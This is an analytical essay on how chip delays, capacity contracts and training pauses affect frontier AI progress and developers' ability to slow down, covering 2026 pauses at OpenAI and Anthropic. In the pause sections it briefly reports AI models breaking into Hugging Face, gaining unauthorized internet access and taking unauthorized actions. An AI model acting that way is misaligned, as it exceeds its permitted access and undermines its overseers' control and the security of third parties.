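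Outsiders know much less about the growth from better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated it at about 3.5 times a year, with a margin of error from about 2 to 37 times. Their estimate is close to an earlier one by other researchers. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post, puts today's rate at perhaps ten times a year.

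| Growth in computing power per year | Growth from better methods per year | Time lost to a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (example) | 3 (example) | 3.3 months |
| 4.1 (OpenAI's capacity) | 3.5 (Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.2 months |
| 5 (Epoch AI's trend) | 3.5 (Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.4 months |
| 5 | 2 (low end of their range) | 4.2 months |
| 5 | 37 (high end of their range) | 1.8 months |
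| 5 | 10 (the LessWrong post) | 2.5 months |

Most of these trends predate 2026, and progress has since sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If all of that speed-up came from methods, a six-month delay would now set a developer back about 1.7 months instead of 3.4, because it could make up the same gap in effective compute in half the time.

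Growth in computing power may also slow down. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two reasons: investors will want to see returns before paying for each further step, and bigger projects take longer to finish. If g fell from 4 to 2 while methods kept improving threefold a year, a six-month delay would set the developer back 2.3 months, because it would have added less computing power in those six months, although its progress would be slower even without the delay.

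### Do better methods need chips too?

In the formula, the contribution of better methods, a, stays the same however few chips the developer has. But researchers find those methods by running experiments, which use most of a frontier developer's research computing. If late chips delay those experiments, the methods arrive late too.

Whitfill and colleagues model the extreme case, using an equation that economists apply to research in general:

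growth of methods = k × growth of experimental computing power

Here k is a constant that measures how much research gains from more experiments, after accounting for ideas getting harder to find. In this model, if a developer's computing power runs six months behind schedule, its methods eventually do too, so its progress is delayed by the full six months.

They also sketch a version in which people contribute. Researchers get two thirds of the weight in research and experimental computing gets one third, k is 0.95, and OpenAI's staff grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. If computing power grows fourfold, a six-month delay sets progress back a little over five months. Researchers have most of the weight but hardly reduce the loss, because the number of staff grows much more slowly than the number of chips, so most of the growth in this model still comes from chips.

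People who see experiments as the bottleneck argue that a promising idea must eventually be tried at scale, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Useful tests also get larger as frontier models do. If a developer has four times as many chips for research but its largest model takes four times as much computing to train, it can run no more experiments near full size than before. Some better methods also use more computing themselves. Bengio and colleagues include among recent gains a technique that lets a model use more computing on each answer.

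The opposing view is that good researchers need fewer experiments. They can choose the most informative ones, design them carefully, and test ideas on small models first. If results from models a thousandth the size reliably held for full-size models, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many tests. AI models can also do a growing share of this work, which would expand the supply of researchers far faster than hiring could.

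If better judgment, from people or AI models, made a developer's experiments twice as productive, the developer could do the same research with half the chips. A six-month delay leaves it with half the chips it would otherwise have if its supply grows fourfold a year, so the improvement would make up for the delay in experiments, though not in the final training run. However, a developer with all its chips could make the same improvement and regain the same proportional lead. Better judgment reduces the effect of a shortage only if it can replace experiments, rather than make each one more valuable.

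AI systems that do research need chips too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore lists several separate shortages that could hold back a developer: chips for experiments, chips for running the AI researchers, chips for training the next model, and data or people for the parts of research that AI can't yet do. A company that replaces some experiments with more AI labour still uses the same pool of chips.

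### Measuring whether researchers can replace chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for an answer in what developers had bought. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If one can easily replace the other, developers should have responded by using many more chips per employee. The study fits the equation

ln(research computing ÷ employees) = constant + σ × ln(pay ÷ price of computing)

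The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which developers increase computing per employee when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing. Chips and people are substitutes if σ is above 1. If it is below 1, they are complements, meaning that each is of limited use without the other, and if it is 0, a developer needs them in fixed proportions.

The data cover OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, in 27 yearly observations. The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between chips and people, was 2.58, so the two looked like good substitutes.

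Whitfill and Wu then replaced research computing with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which is research computing divided by the computing used for training. This gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The two results differ because a unit of computing became cheaper, while the price of an experiment at the scale of the newest models rose faster than wages.

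The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of R&D spending that year. The constant in the equation would absorb an error that stayed the same, but a ratio that changed over the years would bias both estimates. The assumption also makes the near-frontier result partly circular, since it puts training computing on both sides of the equation. The headcounts include people who do no research, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites.

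How much the disagreement matters depends on the size of the change. The table applies the study's formula to a developer for which chips and people start out equally important.

| Change | Research effort if σ = 2.58 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the chips | 73% of before | 71% | 50% |
| A tenth of the chips | 46% | 32% | 10% |
| 100 times the researchers, same chips | 35 times | 10 times | No change |

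An ordinary delay might halve a developer's computing power, which would reduce its research effort by about a quarter or by half, depending on σ. When AI can do the work of a hundred times as many researchers, σ determines whether research speeds up enormously or not at all. This is why most of the literature on the question concerns an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, rather than delays in building data centers.

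Newer theoretical work hasn't settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour in research, but explicitly leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments. METR's investigation at Anthropic is more direct evidence. According to thezvi, METR attributed most of the recent speed-up to AI doing research and observed no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. This favours the view that AI labour can make up for limited computing. But Anthropic was also spending about five times as much on R&D computing as a year earlier, so nobody has observed what its AI researchers would achieve with a fixed number of chips. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version.

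### Forecasts under slower growth

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, while computing power also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill and colleagues asked how time horizons would change if computing power grew more slowly.

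One analysis is based on the assumptions that the time horizon depends on effective compute and that methods improve only through experimental computing. Under these assumptions, the steady trends in time horizons and computing power imply that their growth rates are proportional. If the growth rate of computing power halved, time horizons would double every 14 months instead of every seven. In the version that counts researchers separately, the growth rate of time horizons would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

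To test the link between training computing and time horizons, the team compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family were trained with the same methods. On average, ten times as much training computing gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope for both families explained about 91% of the variation within them, or 95% after a correction for the amount of training text each model received. Most of the time horizons were estimated from other tests, and METR measured the Llama models less carefully than usual. The gains also flattened somewhat for the largest models.

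This test supports the idea that bigger training runs lengthen time horizons. Because it holds methods fixed by design, it can't show that experiments drive improvements in methods, which is the disputed part. The steady growth of both trends doesn't show this either, since the number of researchers was also growing steadily.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by The Information in September 2025. Under these projections, OpenAI's computing power keeps growing at about the historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. The slowdown delays the forecast date for a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If each further increase in computing power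 brings a smaller gain, as the flattening may indicate, even a one-week time horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

Parts of this forecast are already out of date. OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, so the slowdown may come later than the team assumed. Capabilities have also improved faster than before, and the forecast explicitly excludes the possibility that AI labour drives research. The proportional result is still a useful estimate of how much slower compute growth would delay AI progress if chips are the real limit. Researchers also disagree about time horizons, the measure the forecast uses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's data with different statistical models and questions how useful time horizons are for measuring capability, and any forecast that relies on them shares this uncertainty.

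### Deep cuts

A LessWrong post estimates how much progress would slow if a developer's R&D computing were cut to a tenth and then frozen at that level. It uses a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Progress would be about six times slower than if computing were frozen without the cut, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the cut came two years before AI could fully automate programming, the median slowdown would be about five times.

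A lasting cut in computing sets a developer back much more than a late data center does. A developer that falls to a tenth of its planned computing and then resumes fourfold annual growth is between 11 and 20 months behind, depending on whether the shortage also slows improvements in its methods. One that stays at a tenth needs about six years to make the progress it would otherwise make in one.

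The result depends on how the simulation treats past training. Many models of AI progress multiply all the computing a developer has ever used for training by the quality of today's methods. Dividing that total by ten to represent a cut in chips would wrongly imply that the company had lost its best model. Leaving the total unchanged would wrongly let each new method improve training that the company had finished years before. In the post's version, a new method improves only the computing that the company uses from then on. Progress first falls to a tenth of its previous speed, then recovers to about a sixth, because better methods make the remaining chips more productive and each further gain is smaller than it would have been on the faster path.

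The estimate relies partly on a poll of AI researchers about how much research depends on experimental computing, which is itself the disputed question. The estimate may also be too low. The simulation assumes that a developer can keep improving its existing model, but some advances may require training a new one from scratch, which would take up much of the developer's computing capacity if it had only a tenth of the chips.

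Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that moving chips away from capabilities research from January 2027, so that it uses at most 15% of them, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company currently uses 64% of its chips for this research. The delay formula gives a delay of 7 to 13 months for a cut from 64% to 15%, again depending on whether methods are also affected. Their estimate is near the top of that range, which fits their view that research depends heavily on experiments.

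### Chinese developers as a comparison

Chinese developers have worked with far fewer chips than American ones for years, which is the closest thing to a real experiment on the effects of a chip shortage. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The delay formula with g = 4 and a = 3 gives almost the same answer, 13.4 months. This agreement is some support for the growth rates, but it doesn't test the theory, since both calculations extrapolate from past trends.

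*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a smaller ratio, about nine to one, for the two countries' total AI computing power. That would correspond to a lead of less than 11 months.

The observed gap is smaller. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. That figure is based on release dates, and ChinaTalk suggests adding about two months because American developers often use their best models internally before releasing them. Epoch AI also estimates that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This estimate compares two ways of releasing a model rather than the two countries, though some of the strongest open models are Chinese.

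Chinese developers are four to six months closer to American developers than one would expect from their chips. One explanation is that researchers short of chips find cleverer methods, which would support the view that people can replace computing power. ChinaTalk doubts this, citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect developers with fewer chips to find better methods faster than those who can run more experiments. Chinese developers have made important discoveries about efficiency, but American developers can use those too.

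Copying is the other explanation. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, and IFP estimates that this recovers about half of the 13 months. Anthropic reported in February that Chinese companies had collected 16 million exchanges with its models this way, about 13 million of them by MiniMax, and in September it reported a campaign by Alibaba that collected 151 million. Chinese developers also gain by waiting, because they can buy the training tasks and data that American companies paid a premium for months earlier and avoid research directions that others have already found to fail. IFP based its estimate on scarce evidence, including experiments that DeepSeek published, so the true share could easily be a third or two thirds.

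OpenAI and Anthropic have started to hide their models' full reasoning and block suspected copying, which may distinguish the two explanations. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%. If copying explains most of the difference, Chinese models' lag should grow toward a year as the measures take effect. If Chinese developers have found a way to do more research with fewer chips, the lag should stay near seven months. Anthropic expects copiers to find ways around its measures, which would make the result less clear.

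### Why a six-week delay might cost only two or three days

When Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, the AI Futures Project modeled the effect of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect.

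For six weeks, Anthropic did no pretraining, the first long stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but it kept its chips and continued its research. If final training runs take about a tenth of its R&D computing, as they did of OpenAI's, six weeks without pretraining left at most about four days' worth of that computing unused. The loss is smaller if the chips ran experiments or further trained an existing model in the meantime. The delayed run also starts with whatever the researchers learned during those weeks. By comparison, the delay formula would give a little over three weeks if all of Anthropic's chips had arrived six weeks late while its methods kept improving, and stopping all work for six weeks would have set the company back six weeks.

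The simulation's estimate also counts only the delay that remains when dangerous capabilities arrive. The next model may well come out about six weeks late, but those capabilities would arrive several generations of models later, which leaves time to catch up.

A rule that delays every new model would slow progress much more than a single six-week delay. Lifland's group also estimated the effect of making a company wait 14 days before using each new model in its own capabilities research. If the company followed the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The repeated wait has a larger effect because it keeps the company from immediately using its most productive AI researcher each time a better model becomes available.

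The AI Futures Project wants a much stronger slowdown than Anthropic has chosen, so it has some incentive to show that mild measures do little. Its figure is still plausible because a pretraining run uses only a small share of a developer's computing. The figure would be too low if the postponed model had been about to do much of Anthropic's research, since six weeks without it would then have slowed the company's other work.

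### One developer and the whole frontier

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who announced the delay, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate of two or three days, which concerns when AI in general becomes dangerous. Amodei was comparing Anthropic with its competitors, and a company whose best model comes out six weeks late can lose its lead and many of its customers.

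The frontier is the best model that anyone has, so a delay at one company sets it back by at most that company's lead. Suppose the leading developer is two months ahead of the next and a late data center delays it by 3.3 months. The runner-up reaches each new level two months after the leader would have, so the frontier slips by two months and the former leader ends up 1.3 months behind. If the runner-up had been delayed instead, the frontier would not have slipped. SpaceX's Grok 5 is at least nine months late, and other companies' models advanced in the meantime.

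A developer that falls behind while its rivals do not can also recover part of the loss by copying them, as Chinese developers have. The delay formula therefore probably overstates the setback to a single company, unless that company was far ahead and had no one to learn from. The delay may slow the frontier too, because the company publishes fewer ideas for its rivals to use.

Chips that don't reach one developer often reach another. Microsoft took over the Abilene expansion that OpenAI didn't want, and Anthropic and Google have used SpaceX's chips. Total computing capacity stays about the same in such cases, so the effect on frontier progress depends on which developer uses it better. Anthropic's models were ahead of SpaceX's when Anthropic rented Colossus, so the transfer may have sped up frontier progress.

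A shortage of memory chips or electrical equipment holds back every developer at once, so none can catch up by copying a competitor that wasn't delayed. A six-month slip in the growth of all developers' computing power would delay the frontier by 3.3 to 6 months, depending on how much the development of better methods relies on chips. The companies' ranking would hardly change, and outsiders would see the whole field slow down.

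## Do capacity commitments make it harder to slow down for safety?

Developers sometimes delay training to study how a model behaves or to fix weak security. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026, while they owed suppliers for capacity whether or not they used it. Such contracts could discourage a company from delaying training, and how much they do so depends on what the company uses its chips for during the delay.

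### Why commitments could raise the cost

A developer that rents chips by the hour can stop paying for them during a pause, but one with a take-or-pay contract must pay whether or not it uses them. Even Anthropic's SpaceX agreements, which are unusually flexible, will require 90 days' notice, about twice the length of the delay Anthropic announced in November.

A pause also delays the products that are supposed to pay for the computing capacity. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. Older models lose value quickly, and the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, as Kahn points out, so a developer that paused while its rivals released better models could lose sales within months.

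Debt can also come with revenue conditions. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion available from Broadcom and then missed the agreed conditions, the higher interest rate would cost it about $1.7 billion more a year.

The bigger problem is that meeting the commitments requires growth. Anthropic's scheduled payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, an annual rate of about $67 billion. Revenue would have to rise by about three quarters to cover those payments, before salaries or any new contracts. A company that went a year without releasing a better model while its competitors released theirs would probably struggle to grow that much.

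### What the chips could do instead

The reply to this argument is that chips taken off a training run can serve customers. An Anthropic speaker in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* said the company uses its chips "fungibly" for model development, internal work and customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats inference on existing models as the clearest way to earn money from computing power that a slowdown frees up.

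Suppose a developer pays $1 billion a month for a cluster and stops a training run on it for two months. The new model would have earned $1.5 billion a month in profit, so the two-month delay costs $3 billion. If the developer is short of capacity, the freed chips might bring in $2 for each $1 of compute, roughly Anthropic's overall ratio in the second quarter of 2026. If it already has enough capacity, they might bring in only $0.50.

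| What happens to the cluster | Rent over two months | Revenue from serving customers | Profit lost to the late model | Compared with training on schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training continues | $2 billion | 0 | 0 | – |
| Chips serve customers during a shortage | $2 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion better |
| Chips serve customers when capacity is plentiful | $2 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion worse |
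| Chips stand idle | $2 billion | 0 | $3 billion | $3 billion worse |
| Developer hands the chips back | 0 | 0 | $3 billion | $1 billion worse |

The developer owes the same rent in the first four rows, so the rent doesn't affect the choice between them. For a developer that can't return its chips,

gain from pausing = revenue from serving customers − profit lost to the late model

When the chips have no other use, the contract makes a $2 billion difference (the gap between the last two rows). In a shortage, a pause can pay for itself. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, and chips from a postponed training run could have replaced some of that capacity.

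Moving research chips to inference works best when the pause is short and only one company does it. As the months pass, the existing models face newer competitors and lower prices, so revenue per chip falls while the loss from not having a new model grows. If all the large developers moved their research chips to inference at once, they might not find enough customers at current prices, although none would lose business to a rival's newer model.

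### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The previous month, it had found that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards had to stay ahead of the risks of developing and testing models internally. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after the two weeks, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI delayed many other jobs until it had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

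OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The stop did not cover the service that existing customers were using. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This probably affected revenue more directly, because the model was ready for customers.

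The September stop was cheap by OpenAI's standards, even if the chips sat idle. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $1.5 billion over the 11 days of the stop. If the stopped work used a tenth of OpenAI's chips and all of those sat idle, the stop wasted about $150 million. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published what the chips did during that time.

OpenAI gave safety reasons for both stops and doesn't appear to have discussed its supply contracts. It said its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and it won't bill customers for the increase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. During a shortage, the monitoring may be a bigger burden on OpenAI than the pauses were, because it takes up chips every day.

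### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's August announcement by saying it did not need to slow down. Within two weeks, it disclosed that it had paused some of its training environments after Claude took unauthorized actions. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams temporarily stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

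The larger delay came in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, at least six weeks later than planned. He gave two main reasons: to protect the model's weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, he wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

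*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that Amodei expects it to recover some, but not most, of the lost time. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others.

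Amodei mentions neither contracts nor money in his paragraph on the delay. He describes the downside as time lost to rivals, whereas the AI Futures Project expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

Anthropic had already disclosed a pretraining delay of "more than a month", apparently the same one, in its prospectus. It said there that the delay was meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports.

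#### How costly the delay was

The chips probably didn't stand idle. A LessWrong commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would use the time for post-training, which would make the delay part of a normal cycle. Anthropic hasn't published how it used the chips, so outsiders can't rule this out. SpaceX was also due to deliver the last of Anthropic's contracted capacity in December, so a run that starts in January could use more chips than one that started in November, though the timing doesn't show that this was a motive.

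Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. An outsider can't tell a delay for safety from a late data center or an ordinary missed deadline. The article accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

In *Will Anthropic slow down*, Heath (2026) argued in August that a listed company making OpenAI's changes would probably face a strong market reaction. Anthropic's shares instead rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

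Anthropic meanwhile released its products on schedule, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Its current hold on the general release of new frontier models may cost it more than the pretraining delay, because new models bring in most of its revenue. Anthropic previously held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

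These cases show that developers with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments can pause some of their work for weeks. Each announced pause left most of the business running, so they don't show whether a developer could afford to stop all its research for a year.

### Slowing down alone

Anthropic told investors that it would admit outside evaluators on its own but that the rest of its plan for pacing AI development needed the whole industry, according to thezvi. It said that using AI to build better AI was central to its business and that it expected to lose to its rivals without it. It also warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, Yeni Şafak reports.

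Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set conditions under which the company would stop developing more capable models. The third version dropped the commitment to slow or stop unilaterally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, includes a list of complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin that mentions this change. Amodei responded with a list of costly decisions that Anthropic had made for safety, including the Mythos delay. He still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

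Competition explains this reluctance better than contracts do. A developer with no debts would still lose customers if it stopped and its rivals did not. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter saying that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Commitments make falling behind more dangerous, because a company with large fixed payments can fail after a drop in sales that a company with few obligations would survive.

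The share sale makes it harder for Anthropic to slow down in some ways and easier in others. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Anthropic now has outside shareholders who expect growth, and its directors must weigh the shareholders' interests against the company's public-benefit purpose. But the sale raised $81.3 billion, more than the $70.7 billion of commitments that fall due in the year to September 2027. Money from shares doesn't have to be repaid, so it gives Anthropic more room to pause than the same amount of debt would.

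### Capacity as a means of restraint

Because developers rent most of their chips, their suppliers could slow them down by withholding capacity. SpaceX can give Anthropic notice on one of their agreements from January 2027 and on the other from March, so it could have all its chips back in late May at the earliest. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Musk expressed support for the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September, so it's conceivable that SpaceX would use this right against a customer it considered reckless.

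Taking chips back from Anthropic would be a poor safety measure. SpaceX could use them to train Grok or rent them to another developer, so total AI development might not slow. If Anthropic chose to protect its training runs, the loss would affect its customers before its research. And because SpaceX competes with Anthropic, nobody could be sure that safety was the real reason. No supplier appears to have cut off a developer on safety grounds.

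A government could apply the same rule to every developer. The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors with broad access to the companies check how each company divides its computing power. In the simplest version, a developer would have to use all its computing power to serve outside customers, which amounts to a pause on training. A later version would require at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company publishes, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. The safety share would start lower, perhaps at 5%, while auditors learned whether the rules worked. Publication would discourage companies from disguising capabilities research as safety work, because their competitors could use the results.

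This plan addresses the cost of pausing, because developers keep their chips and can earn the money to pay for them. But they would need many more customers. Anthropic spent at most 34% of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Raising that share to 70% would double its serving capacity, and raising it to 100% would nearly triple it. Anthropic still had more demand than it could serve that autumn, but nobody knows whether customers would buy that much more without large price cuts.

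Developers could also get around the rules by generating training data before the rules take effect, or by having an outside customer generate it and sell it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. It concedes that a fixed percentage gains most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak, when that time is least valuable.

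Amodei prefers to restrict models directly. He wants a law that would let the government block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. The law would also ban developers from using a significantly better model in capabilities research for its first 60 to 90 days. Lifland supports both measures but thinks limits on research computing would work better than rules that depend on each model's capabilities.

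#### Concentrated power

A regulator that can stop training could misuse its power over the companies. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Amodei's essay, reports criticism from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan and complains that Amodei doesn't propose a way to control the officials who could stop training. He also expects the largest developers to write rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

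The design of the rule affects this risk. The AI Futures Project argues that a computing limit applies equally to all frontier companies, so a government can't easily use it to punish a company it dislikes. Judgments about whether a particular model is too dangerous leave more room for favoritism. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland sees serious problems with giving the government this power but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

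#### Moving work abroad

A limit on American data centers could push training abroad. Chinese developers already rent chips outside China, and American developers could rent them abroad too. A large new site takes years to build, but developers could move work to existing foreign sites sooner. A rule that applies to companies rather than data centers would cover their training in any country. Enforcing it would still require inspectors with access to foreign sites, and it would not bind foreign companies.

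Outsiders can find most very large data centers in satellite images, but the images don't show whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers. Methods that spread training over many smaller sites would make any limit on individual sites harder to enforce.

Competition with China is the main obstacle to slowing down. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long they could slow down without losing the lead. The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and fewer advances to steal. Lifland nevertheless believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years and therefore require an international agreement.

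Governments already restrain developers by controlling computing power, but only through chip exports. Amodei wants to keep the American restrictions on sales to China and supports three bills, which thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* identifies as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Such restrictions may make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto reports that China dismissed Amodei's September plan as a "Cold War playbook", and President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".
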